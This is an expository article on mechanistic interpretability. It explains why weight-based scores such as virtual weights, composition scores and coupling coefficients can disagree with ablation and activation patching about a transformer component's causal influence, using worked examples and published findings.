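# When weight magnitudes mislead about a component's causal influence

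## Connection strength and causal effect

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Some of the numbers involved, the weights (or parameters), stay fixed after training. The network computes the rest, the activations, from the input on each run. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from these internals. They study components, which are parts of the network that can be examined alone, such as an attention head, a neuron, a learned feature or a direction. To find out what a component does, they mainly either read the weights that connect it to the rest of the network, or run the network, change the component's activation and measure what happens to the output.

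The two methods can give opposite answers about the same component. A component with strong connections may have no influence on the network's output, while one with weak connections may have a large one. This happens because of how components pass information to each other in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

### The residual stream and its components

A transformer language model cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, a list of numbers that at first represents only that token and its place in the text. In small models the vector has hundreds of entries, in large ones it can have tens of thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which contains an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and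 adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

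where h is the stream and h′ is the stream after the attention update. Applied layer after layer, the formula makes the final vector a plain sum: the original token embedding plus every update from every block. A last fixed matrix, the unembedding, converts that sum into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

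A neuron in an MLP has two fixed vectors, a read vector and a write vector, each with as many entries as the stream. The neuron computes the dot product of its read vector with the stream, which is large when the two point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they are opposed. A nonlinear function turns this number into the neuron's activation. The classic choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The neuron then multiplies its write vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. It therefore writes along the same line on every input, and only the amount varies.

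Many recent language models use gated neurons instead. A gated neuron has two read vectors and one write vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the activation of the common SwiGLU type as

Swish(gate vector · x) × (linear input vector · x),

where x is the stream and Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, close to zero for strongly negative readings. The first factor is the gate, and it sets how much of the other reading passes. Since that other reading can have either sign, the same neuron adds its write vector in one context and subtracts it in another. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families with this design; Google's Gemma models use a close variant.

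Neurons work on one token position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. Each head has four fixed matrices. Three of them compute a query, a key and a value from the stream at every position. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to 1. The head then averages the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream through the fourth matrix, the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices separately determine what it takes. The proportions are often called attention weights, but they are activations that differ for every input, not weights in the sense used here.

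Most of these equations leave out the normalisation step that rescales the stream before a block reads it. Once the fixed parts of this step are folded into the neighbouring weights, the step multiplies the stream by a single number on any given input, so Barez and colleagues drop it from their notation. However, that number changes from input to input.

### Weight, activation and contribution

An early neuron writes to the residual stream along one vector, and a later neuron reads from it along another. Components only add to the stream, so the early neuron's update is still in the sum that the later neuron reads. Ignoring normalisation, each unit of activation in the early neuron shifts the later neuron's reading by the dot product of the write and read vectors. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term virtual weight for such products, which link components that no single parameter connects.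 A coupling coefficient puts a similar comparison on a scale from 0 to 1.

A weight measures the strength of a connection, but not how the network's output would change if someone changed the early neuron. For example, suppose a linear target receives input from two sources, A with a weight of 5 and B with a weight of 0.1. If A has an activation of 0 and B has an activation of 100, the target's total input is 5 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. All of it comes from B, even though A's connection is fifty times as strong.

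| Source | Weight | Activation | Contribution | Change in reading if the source is set to 0 | Change in reading if the source rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| B | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | −10 | +0.1 |

A connection's contribution is its weight times the activation of its source. Anyone who ranks connections by weight alone implicitly assumes that all sources are about equally active. This is a poor assumption for learned features, because their training pushes most of them to zero on most inputs.

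In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) derive the same split for language models. They train transcoders, which are wide substitutes for MLP layers in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one at the same token position is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its write vector with the later feature's read vector. The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is the same for every input. If the path runs between two positions through an attention head, the contribution is also multiplied by the head's attention score, which depends on the input too.

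A contribution to a target may not affect the output. If the target in the example is a ReLU neuron with a constant offset of −20, the contribution of 10 raises its pre-activation from −20 to −10, so its activation remains zero and nothing downstream changes. Similarly, a source that raises every logit by 10 leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. When a contribution does change the target's activation, later components may amplify or cancel the change.

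### Direct, indirect and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) borrows three definitions from causal inference to keep these possibilities apart. It treats the transformer as a causal graph in which every activation is a variable. An experimenter picks a component and an input, changes the component's activation, and measures the effect on an output, such as the logit of the most likely next token.

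- The total effect is the change in the output measure when the network recomputes everything that comes after the component. "Causal effect" without further qualification means this.
- The direct effect is the change when all other activations stay at the values they had on the original run.
- The indirect effect is the change when the component itself keeps its original value, but everything between it and the output takes the values that the intervention would have produced.

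One can almost calculate a component's direct effect on the logits from weights alone. If the final normalisation factor stays fixed, the logits are a linear function of all the updates in the residual stream. Setting a component to zero therefore has a direct effect equal to its own contribution with the sign reversed, which one can calculate from one activation and the unembedding matrix. This calculation doesn't work for the indirect effect, which passes through every nonlinearity along the way. Some components affect a prediction only indirectly. For example, a neuron at an early token position can influence the prediction at the last position only if at least one attention head carries the information across.

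A toy model from the same paper shows how much direct and total effects can differ. The model's output is the sum of a component x and a later component f. On one input, x is 10 and f is 0, so the output is 10, but f rises to 10 whenever x is missing. Setting x to zero therefore has a direct effect of −10 and an indirect effect of +10, for a total effect of zero. An experimenter who measured only the total effect would conclude that x does nothing, although x supplied the entire output before it was removed. McGrath and colleagues call this pattern self-repair. They also describe erasure, in which f always equals −x, so the output is zero whether or not x is present.

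In both toy cases, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the output is a sum. They do not always add up this way. If the output were x multiplied by a later component that falls to zero along with x, either change alone would reduce the output to zero, so the two effects would add up to twice the actual loss. Gated neurons and attention heads both multiply activations in this way.

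McGrath and colleagues compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, and also its total effect by ablation, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation gave the smaller score, even though it removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that rely on it. The two scores correlated poorly except in the late layers. Later components compensated for the ablation, most strongly in the middle layers, where they made up for roughly 70 per cent of the lost logit. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The experiment covers one model and only whole layers, so it cannot show how single heads or neurons behave, but it does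 show that neither measure can substitute for the other.

### Why researchers read weights

Although a weight leaves much about a component's causal influence undetermined, weights are an attractive starting point because they are the same for every input. The result of an intervention holds only for the inputs on which someone ran it.

Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a feature that responds to Polish surnames. Patching, which means copying activations from one run into another, might show that this feature activates some later feature on a given sentence. It would not show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when the Polish-surname feature is active. Testing more sentences reduces this uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it, and averaging the results hides which inputs the connection mattered for.

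Weights can instead be analyzed without running the model on any text. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the same researchers computed the dot product of one feature's read vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish. Gerstner and Schütze likewise sorted the MLP neurons of 12 language models using only the angles between their read and write vectors. Neurons that reinforce the direction they detect predominate in the early-middle layers, while later layers tend more towards neurons that remove it.

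Reading weights also requires little data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, notes that activation-based methods need large datasets just to collect the activations. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) raise the more basic concern that linear and gradient-based estimates of how features interact are only weakly guaranteed to hold on other inputs. But they concede that the nonlinear functions inside ordinary MLPs make it hard to trace a computation through the weights.

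For every input, if the source has a given activation, the target's reading shifts by that activation times the weight. Whether the source ever has that activation depends on the data, and the weight contains no information about it.

Weight readings and interventions can disagree for several reasons. The source may be inactive on the inputs that matter, like A in the example. Competing paths may outweigh the connection. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found that the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any next token pointed to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths suppressed that continuation so strongly that the weight hardly affected the model's predictions. A gate or an attention pattern may amplify a weak connection or block a strong one. Later components may compensate for an ablated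 component, in which case ablation understates its contribution. The result also depends on the choice of intervention. Setting source A to zero changes nothing because it is already inactive, but raising it by one unit moves the target by 5.

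## How components are scored from their weights

A weight-only score takes one or more parameter matrices and returns a number or a list of numbers. Common scores differ in how many components they involve and whether they keep or discard the size of the weights.

### Norms and virtual weights

The simplest score is the norm, or length, of a single weight vector, computed as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of a read vector is the largest reading that a stream vector of length 1 can produce. The norm of a write vector is the length of the update that the neuron adds per unit of activation. For a whole matrix, researchers usually use the Frobenius norm, which applies the same formula to all the entries.

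Mechanistic Validity's *B05 — Norm Trajectory*, a page of software documentation, describes a test that compares the norms of attention heads in a suspected circuit with those of the other heads. The page interprets a ratio above 1.5 to mean that the circuit's heads can amplify signals substantially more than the others. But as Mechanistic Validity acknowledges, a head with a large norm may amplify directions unrelated to the task.

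A virtual weight describes a pair of components. Between two neurons it is a single number, but each attention head has four matrices, so Elhage and colleagues first combine these into two. The OV matrix, the product of the output and value matrices, maps what the head reads at the attended position to what it writes at the current one. The QK matrix, the product of the query and key matrices, takes the stream vectors at two positions and returns a score for how well they match, which goes into the softmax.

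Multiplying the embedding, the OV matrix and the unembedding gives a table with one row for each token the head might attend to and one column for each possible next token. Each entry is how much the head directly adds to the logit of the column's token when it attends only to the row's token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries.

In one-layer models without MLPs, such tables are detailed enough to expose the model's mistakes. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. One matrix determines that "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the other determines that attending to "keep" makes "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

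Virtual weights greatly outnumber the parameters that produce them. The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. These virtual weights can't vary independently, because every connection goes through the same 256-dimensional residual stream.

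That model has no normalisation, so each product of matrices is exact. In a deeper model with normalisation, such a product covers only a direct linear path and omits the routes through the MLPs and attention heads in between.

### Projection onto the vocabulary

The virtual weights are easy to interpret when the later component is the unembedding. Multiplying a neuron's write vector by the unembedding matrix gives the amount that one unit of activation adds directly to each vocabulary token's logit (again ignoring normalisation). Researchers then look at the tokens with the highest and lowest values.

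Gerstner and Schütze did this for neurons in the late layers of OLMo-7B, an open language model. One neuron in layer 28 promotes "review" and related tokens, and one in layer 29 promotes "these". The layer 29 neuron's two read vectors, projected in the same way, point towards predictions such as "today" and "nowadays", which makes sense because "these days" means much the same. The researchers say they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, so the examples don't show how often the method works.

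Learned features can give equally clear lists. In the one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a feature for Chinese text has its largest virtual weights to East Asian punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative virtual weights suppress Latin-script tokens such as "European".

The projection measures only a neuron's direct effect, which is nearly the whole effect for a neuron in the last MLP layer. But an early neuron may matter mainly because of how later components use its update, and its list of tokens can then be a poor guide to its function.

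A head in GPT-2 small can write along 64 independent directions, so it has no single list of tokens. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) project each token's unembedding vector onto the space the head can write to and rank tokens by the length of the projection. They first subtract the average token vector and scale the results to equal length, which lowers the rank of less interpretable tokens. Since a length has no sign, the ranking shows which tokens the head can affect but not whether it promotes or suppresses them.

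### The composition score and the coupling coefficient

An earlier attention head can affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues defined a composition score for each case. For keys it is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖),

where W_OV belongs to the earlier head, W_QK to the later one, and the bars denote Frobenius norms. The score for queries uses the transpose of W_QK, and the score for values uses the later head's own OV matrix. By default they subtract the score expected from random matrices of the same shapes.

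In a two-layer model without MLPs, the score linked a first-layer head that attends to the previous token with several second-layer induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. The first-layer head records at each position which token came just before. The induction heads use that record in their keys, so their queries can find the position after the earlier occurrence.

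The published diagram contained an error. The software had reordered the matrices to save time, which is valid when computing eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The corrected scores still showed the link to the previous-token head, along with more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends the score to every kind of component. If W is the matrix through which a component writes and R is the matrix through which a later one reads, their coupling coefficient is

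C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

A neuron's write vector can be used as W, or its read vector as R. The embedding can also be a writer, and the unembedding a reader.

What C measures becomes clearer after a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate channels. Each channel measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a number called the singular value, and writes it along an output direction. The channels' input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are their output directions. Suppose channel k of the reader has singular value σ and channel l of the writer has singular value s. The strength of the connection between them is then σ × s × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the writer's output direction and the reader's input direction. Squaring these strengths, adding them up over all pairs of channels and dividing by the squared norms gives

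C² = Σ p_k q_l cos² θ_kl.

Here p_k is channel k's share of the reader's total squared singular values, and q_l is channel l's share of the writer's. Each set of shares sums to 1, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines.

For example, suppose a writer and a reader each have two channels, with 90 and 10 per cent of the total, and use the same two directions of the stream. If the strong channels line up, C² is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so C is about 0.91. If each strong channel lines up with the other side's weak one, C² is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so C is about 0.42. C differs even though the two components share the same space in both cases.

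C is 0 if the reader picks up nothing that the writer can write. It is 1 only if each side has a single channel and the two channels point along the same line. For a pair of neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine between the write vector and the read vector. Suppose two heads have 64 equally strong channels each, and one reads from exactly the space the other writes to. They overlap completely, but C² is 1/64, so C is only 0.125, which would be an unremarkable score for two neurons.

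C also has no sign, so virtual weights of −3 and +3 give the same coupling if the norms are the same, even though the first inhibits the later neuron and the second excites it.

### What counts as a high score

Two components with unrelated weights still have some overlap. Wang proves that if one side is rotated at random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. The squared cosines between any direction and d perpendicular axes sum to 1, so for a random direction each averages 1/d. C² is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so it also averages 1/d. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the chance level of C² is about 0.0013, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

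The spread around this average does depend on the singular values. With a single channel on each side, C² varies widely across rotations, but a writer with equal strength in all d directions gives exactly 1/d for every rotation. Wang derives the variance for each pair and uses it to express scores in standard deviations from chance.

Scores in trained models are far from chance. In GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of head pairs score at least two standard deviations above chance for keys, and another 34 per cent score at least two below. In randomly initialised models, only 2 to 3 per cent of pairs fall outside that range on either side. The contrast is larger for neurons. Of the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, about 14 should have an absolute cosine of 0.2 or more by chance, but 140,927 do.

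Training has clearly shaped these alignments, but scores above chance are too common to show which connections are important. Wang therefore compares each pair with others of the same type that are the same number of layers apart, and keeps only those that stand out. This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate connections between heads.

Even heads that are known to interact don't always have high composition scores. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed these scores for a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small by intervention. The circuit completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once. Its inhibition heads stop a later mover head from copying the repeated name. The composition scores between these heads were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

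This may be because C² averages over all channels, so if two heads communicate through one channel out of 64, the other 63 also affect the score. Merullo and colleagues therefore split the earlier head into its channels and scored each one separately. One channel of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with the mover head. The approach worked for the query and value connections they examined but not for the key connection.

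Yamagiwa and colleagues object that the composition score gives more weight to directions with large singular values, so a few dominant directions can hide how much the others overlap. Their projection kernel ignores the singular values and compares only the spaces that two matrices span. It finds the closest pair of directions in the two spaces, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on, and sums the squared cosines of the angle within each pair. For heads in GPT-2 small, it ranges from 0 to 64. In the two-channel example above, it would give the maximum of 2 in both cases.

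Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two measures rank connections similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that fall comes from the selection itself, which removes all pairs that are low on both measures. Still, anyone who inspects only the strongest connections will see quite different ones depending on the measure used.

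### Cosines within a gated neuron

Scores can also compare the vectors within a single neuron, which shows how its output relates to what it detects. A gated neuron has a gate vector, a linear input vector and an output vector (the write vector), which give three cosines, one for each pair.

Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by the last two cosines. They treat a cosine as clearly nonzero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5, which gives six classes.

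| Class | Cosine of linear input and output | Absolute cosine of gate and output | What the neuron does when its gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Adds more of the direction that both readings detect |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Near 0 | Strengthens the input direction if the gate detects something else |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Removes the direction that both readings detect |
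| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Near 0 | Weakens the input direction if the gate detects something else |
| Proportional change | Near 0 | Above 0.5 | Adds or subtracts the gate direction, depending on the other reading |
| Orthogonal output | Near 0 | Near 0 | Writes a direction unlike either of those it reads |

The sign of the gate–output cosine doesn't matter. Reversing both the linear input vector and the write vector flips that sign but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel.

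In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons fall outside the orthogonal-output class, and half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 per cent of that quarter are conditional enrichment neurons. These proportions depend on the threshold, as Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge. Many neurons in the orthogonal-output class have cosines below 0.5 but consistently on one side of zero, so they also reinforce or weaken what they detect to some extent.

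A neuron's gate and linear input vectors can also detect the same concept when the cosine between them is small. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1), so a neuron that reads along both can check twice for a concept in the direction (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and point out that it makes detection more precise. If both readings used (1, 0), any input with a positive first coordinate would give a positive activation. With one reading on each axis, both coordinates have to be positive (leaving aside the small negative values of Swish).

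Cosines between a neuron's weight vectors can mislead about what the neuron usually does. In one depletion neuron of OLMo-7B, the gate and linear input vectors have a cosine of −0.72, so their dot products with the residual stream should tend to have opposite signs, which would make the activation negative. But on real text the neuron often activates positively, because the residual stream often contains information both for and against the token "again".

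### Why raw magnitude is not a property of the function

Different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, a gated neuron's activation is proportional to its linear reading, and its update is that activation times its write vector. Multiplying the linear input vector (a row of the matrix that model code usually calls the up-projection) by 10 makes the activation ten times as large on every input. If the write vector (a column of the output matrix) is also divided by 10, the neuron adds exactly the same update as before. This rescaling changes several of the scores without changing the model's outputs.

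Suppose that on some input the gate factor is 2 and the linear reading is 3, and that a later neuron reads this one with a virtual weight of 0.5.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the linear input vector | 1 | 10 |
| Norm of the write vector | 1 | 0.1 |
| Virtual weight from an earlier neuron to the linear input | 0.4 | 4 |
| Activation | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 30 = 60 |
| Virtual weight to the later neuron | 0.5 | 0.05 |
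| Contribution to the later neuron | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 60 × 0.05 = 3 |
| Cosine of linear input and output | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Product of the two norms | 1 | 1 |

This neuron would fall far down a ranking by the strength of outgoing connections and rise in a ranking by the strength of incoming ones. Its projection onto the vocabulary also shrinks tenfold, but the tokens stay in the same order.

ReLU neurons can be rescaled in the same way by any positive factor, provided the offset is scaled along with the read vector. The gate vector of a SwiGLU neuron cannot, because Swish(10z) is not 10 × Swish(z). A longer gate vector makes the gate sharper as well as stronger, so its norm affects the function.

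Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, influences the scaling factor. The penalty is smallest when the linear input and write vectors are equally long, so it pushes their norms together. Magnitudes in a trained model may therefore be less arbitrary than in the example, but the function itself doesn't determine them.

Attention heads allow much larger weight changes that leave behavior the same. One can multiply the value matrix by any invertible matrix and the output matrix by its inverse without affecting what the head does. The norms of the two separate matrices therefore mean little, but their product, the OV matrix, doesn't change. The composition score and the coupling coefficient use such combined matrices, so they don't change either. Wang gives another reason to use the full QK matrix when scoring connections to a head's keys. A direction that the keys read but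 no query matches has no effect on attention, and the QK matrix gives it no weight.

Cosines are unaffected by rescaling any single neuron, and the projection kernel is unaffected by any change of coordinates inside a head. However, neither measures gain, the factor by which a component amplifies its input. If the write vector in the example became ten times longer and nothing else changed, the neuron's effect on the stream would be ten times as large, but every cosine would stay the same. The coupling coefficient also does not depend on the overall size of either matrix, though it does reflect the relative strength of their channels, which the projection kernel does not. Measuring gain independently of arbitrary choices of scale or coordinates requires a combined quantity, such as the norm of the OV matrix or the product of a gated neuron's linear input and output norms.

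However, cosines can change even when the model's function does not. In a model without normalisation, one could double one stream coordinate in everything that writes to it and halve it in everything that reads from it. This would leave all virtual weights the same but change the cosines between writers and readers. Yamagiwa and colleagues raise the general form of this objection to the composition score.

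Normalisation mostly rules out such changes, because it depends on the length of the stream vector, which stretching one coordinate would alter. But the normalisation step also multiplies each coordinate by its own fixed factor, and researchers have to fold these factors into the reading weights before they calculate any cosine. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that standard preprocessing of this kind substantially changes composition scores, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both prepared the weights the same way.

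Folding can't remove the factor that varies with the input. At any one position, this factor scales all of a given reader's inputs equally, so, as Wang notes, it doesn't change the ranking of connections into that reader. Comparisons between paths through different layers are less reliable, because each normalisation step multiplies the signal by a different amount.

### What the weights leave out

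Even a score that no rescaling changes lacks three kinds of information. One is how often and how strongly the source is active, which distinguished sources A and B in the earlier example. Of two neurons with identical norms and cosines, one could be active on half of all tokens and the other on one in a million.

Weights alone also don't show whether two components are ever active together. Wang describes the communication map as showing potential connectivity rather than traffic. Strongly aligned neuron pairs in GPT-2 small do tend to be active together, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, but measuring this required running the model on text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, many virtual weights between learned features go unused over millions of tokens because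 the two features are never active at the same time.

A composition score between two heads gives each channel of the QK matrix the same weight for every sentence, so it can't show which channels a head is using on a particular one. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split GPT-2 small's attention scores into contributions from each channel, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Typically 20 or fewer of the 64 channels accounted for a score, and often only two or three did, but which ones depended on the input.

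Finally, a score for one connection leaves out the other paths that reach the same target. One feature in the one-layer model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* is strongly active only on newline tokens. Its largest positive virtual weights come from token positions, which would suggest that it detects a position in the text. But position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and the two inputs add up to a roughly constant amount, so position explains almost nothing about when the feature is active. The direct weight from the newline token is small and ranks far below the largest weights.

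## How ablation and patching measure influence

Ablation and activation patching both measure a component's total effect by overwriting its activation. Most of the studies below measure the output by the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a competing one. The measured effect depends on the value written in and on the activations in the rest of the network.

### Ablation and the replacement value

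Ablation removes the information that a component carries about the input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write its result as

Δ = loss of the ablated model − loss of the full model,

with the loss measured against the full model's own predictions. A larger Δ means more damage. The replacement value can come from several places:

- Zero ablation writes in zero.
- Mean ablation writes in the component's average over a set of inputs.
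- Resample ablation writes in the value that the component takes on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation takes the value from a matched prompt that shares most of the words but lacks the information the task needs.
- Optimal ablation writes in whichever constant gives the smallest average loss. No formula gives this constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

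These methods can give very different results. Suppose one component has an activation of 4, 5 or 6, equally often, and adds twice that activation to a logit. Another has an activation of −3 or 3, equally often, and a later component squares this number before adding it to the logit. The table shows how much each method changes the logit when the activations are 5 and 3. Optimal ablation uses squared error as its loss.

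| Replacement | Activation 4, 5 or 6, then doubled | Activation −3 or 3, then squared |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | −9 |
| Mean | 0 | −9 |
| Resample | −2, 0 or +2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 0 | 0 |

In the left-hand column, zero ablation mostly removes an offset present on every input. In the right-hand column, the mean is 0, a value the component never takes.

The offset problem also occurs in real models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used zero ablation to select 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons cut the margin by 24 per cent. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the margin. The activations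 were nearly constant, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. The answer depended on a steady signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information specific to a question.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's output does damage. It can delete information about the input, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing makes the network process the input as if it were a different one, or gives it a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Any replacement chosen independently of the input deletes all the information the component carried, so if one such replacement does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. A random replacement can't have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from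 many constants.

They measured each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the earlier name-completion task, in which the model must supply the name that has appeared only once. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33 per cent of the loss from mean ablation, 18 per cent of that from resampling and 11 per cent of that from zeroing. By this standard, most of the loss measured with the usual methods came from spoofing. Whether the standard is right depends on what one means by importance. Under optimal ablation, Yavuz's 12 neurons would have almost no importance, although removing their signal reduces the margin by more than a quarter.

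### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching uses a pair of prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one that doesn't call for the same answer. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the component's activation from each.
2. Run one of the prompts again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored value from the other.
3. Let all later components recompute, and compare the margin with that of the unpatched run.

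Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run. Denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run. Let Y(r, m) be the margin when the rest of the network runs on prompt r and the component takes its activation from prompt m. Then

noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted),

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted).

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of everything else. For example, suppose components C and D both have an activation of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and an experimenter patches C.

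| Output | Noising effect of C | Denoising effect of C | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C + D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C × D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The larger of C and D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the output needs both components, only noising detects C. If either is enough, only denoising does.

Interactions can be as large as the effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of name-completion prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted versions. One mover head in layer 9 had the largest denoising effect, 2.575, but its interaction of −2.281 left a noising effect of only 0.294, the twelfth largest. Nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass on its position showed the reverse pattern. All nine ranked among the top 26 heads by noising effect, but only one did by denoising effect. Restoring one of these heads in a corrupted run does little because that prompt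 has no repeated name to detect.

The choice of prompts affects the size of the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves between the prompts, how far the rest of the stream moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later computation is linear over that range, there is no interaction. On a grammar task whose prompts differ in a single word, the noising and denoising rankings of heads in GPT-2 small correlated at 0.996. On the name-completion task with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Researchers often check their methods on transformers compiled from short programs, but 99 of 129 such models had no measurable interaction, so good results there may not carry over to trained models.

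Groups of components interact too. Noising all 144 heads at once lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by noising only the 26 heads of the known circuit. The other 118 heads added 1.44 to the margin while the circuit was intact but subtracted 1.08 once it was noised, so no single value describes their importance in both cases.

### Patching a single path

Activation patching changes what every later component receives. Path patching changes what one chosen receiver gets from one chosen sender:

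1. Store the sender's output on the clean and the corrupted prompt.
2. In a clean run, give the receiver a copy of the residual stream in which the sender's corrupted output replaces its clean output. All other components read the ordinary stream.
3. Record what the receiver now writes, insert it into another clean run, and let the later components recompute.

The effect is the clean margin minus the margin at the end of step 3. Li and Janson define the ablation of a connection the same way, except that a constant replaces the sender's corrupted output.

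Path patching comes closest of these interventions to testing a virtual weight. Suppose the sender is a neuron whose activation falls from 3 on the clean prompt to 1 on the corrupted one, and its virtual weight to the receiver is 0.5. If normalisation stays fixed, the receiver's pre-activation falls by 1, which is the drop in the sender's activation multiplied by the weight. The effect on the model's output also depends on the receiver. If the receiver is a ReLU neuron with a clean pre-activation of 4, its activation also falls by 1. If its clean pre-activation is −5, its activation stays at 0.

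### Contrast and level

Patching and ablation can disagree even when components simply add up. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers a model that chooses between two answers by the sign of a score. Each component contributes its activation times a fixed factor. Patching in the value from a donor prompt changes the score by

factor × (activation on the donor − activation on the current input),

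while zero ablation changes it by

−factor × activation on the current input.

Patching measures the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, while ablation measures its contribution on one of them, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. Suppose the score is −1 and there are several components, each with a factor of 1, an activation of −0.5 on the current input and an activation of 1 on the donor. Patching any one of them raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, and flips the answer. Ablating any one raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, and leaves the answer unchanged.

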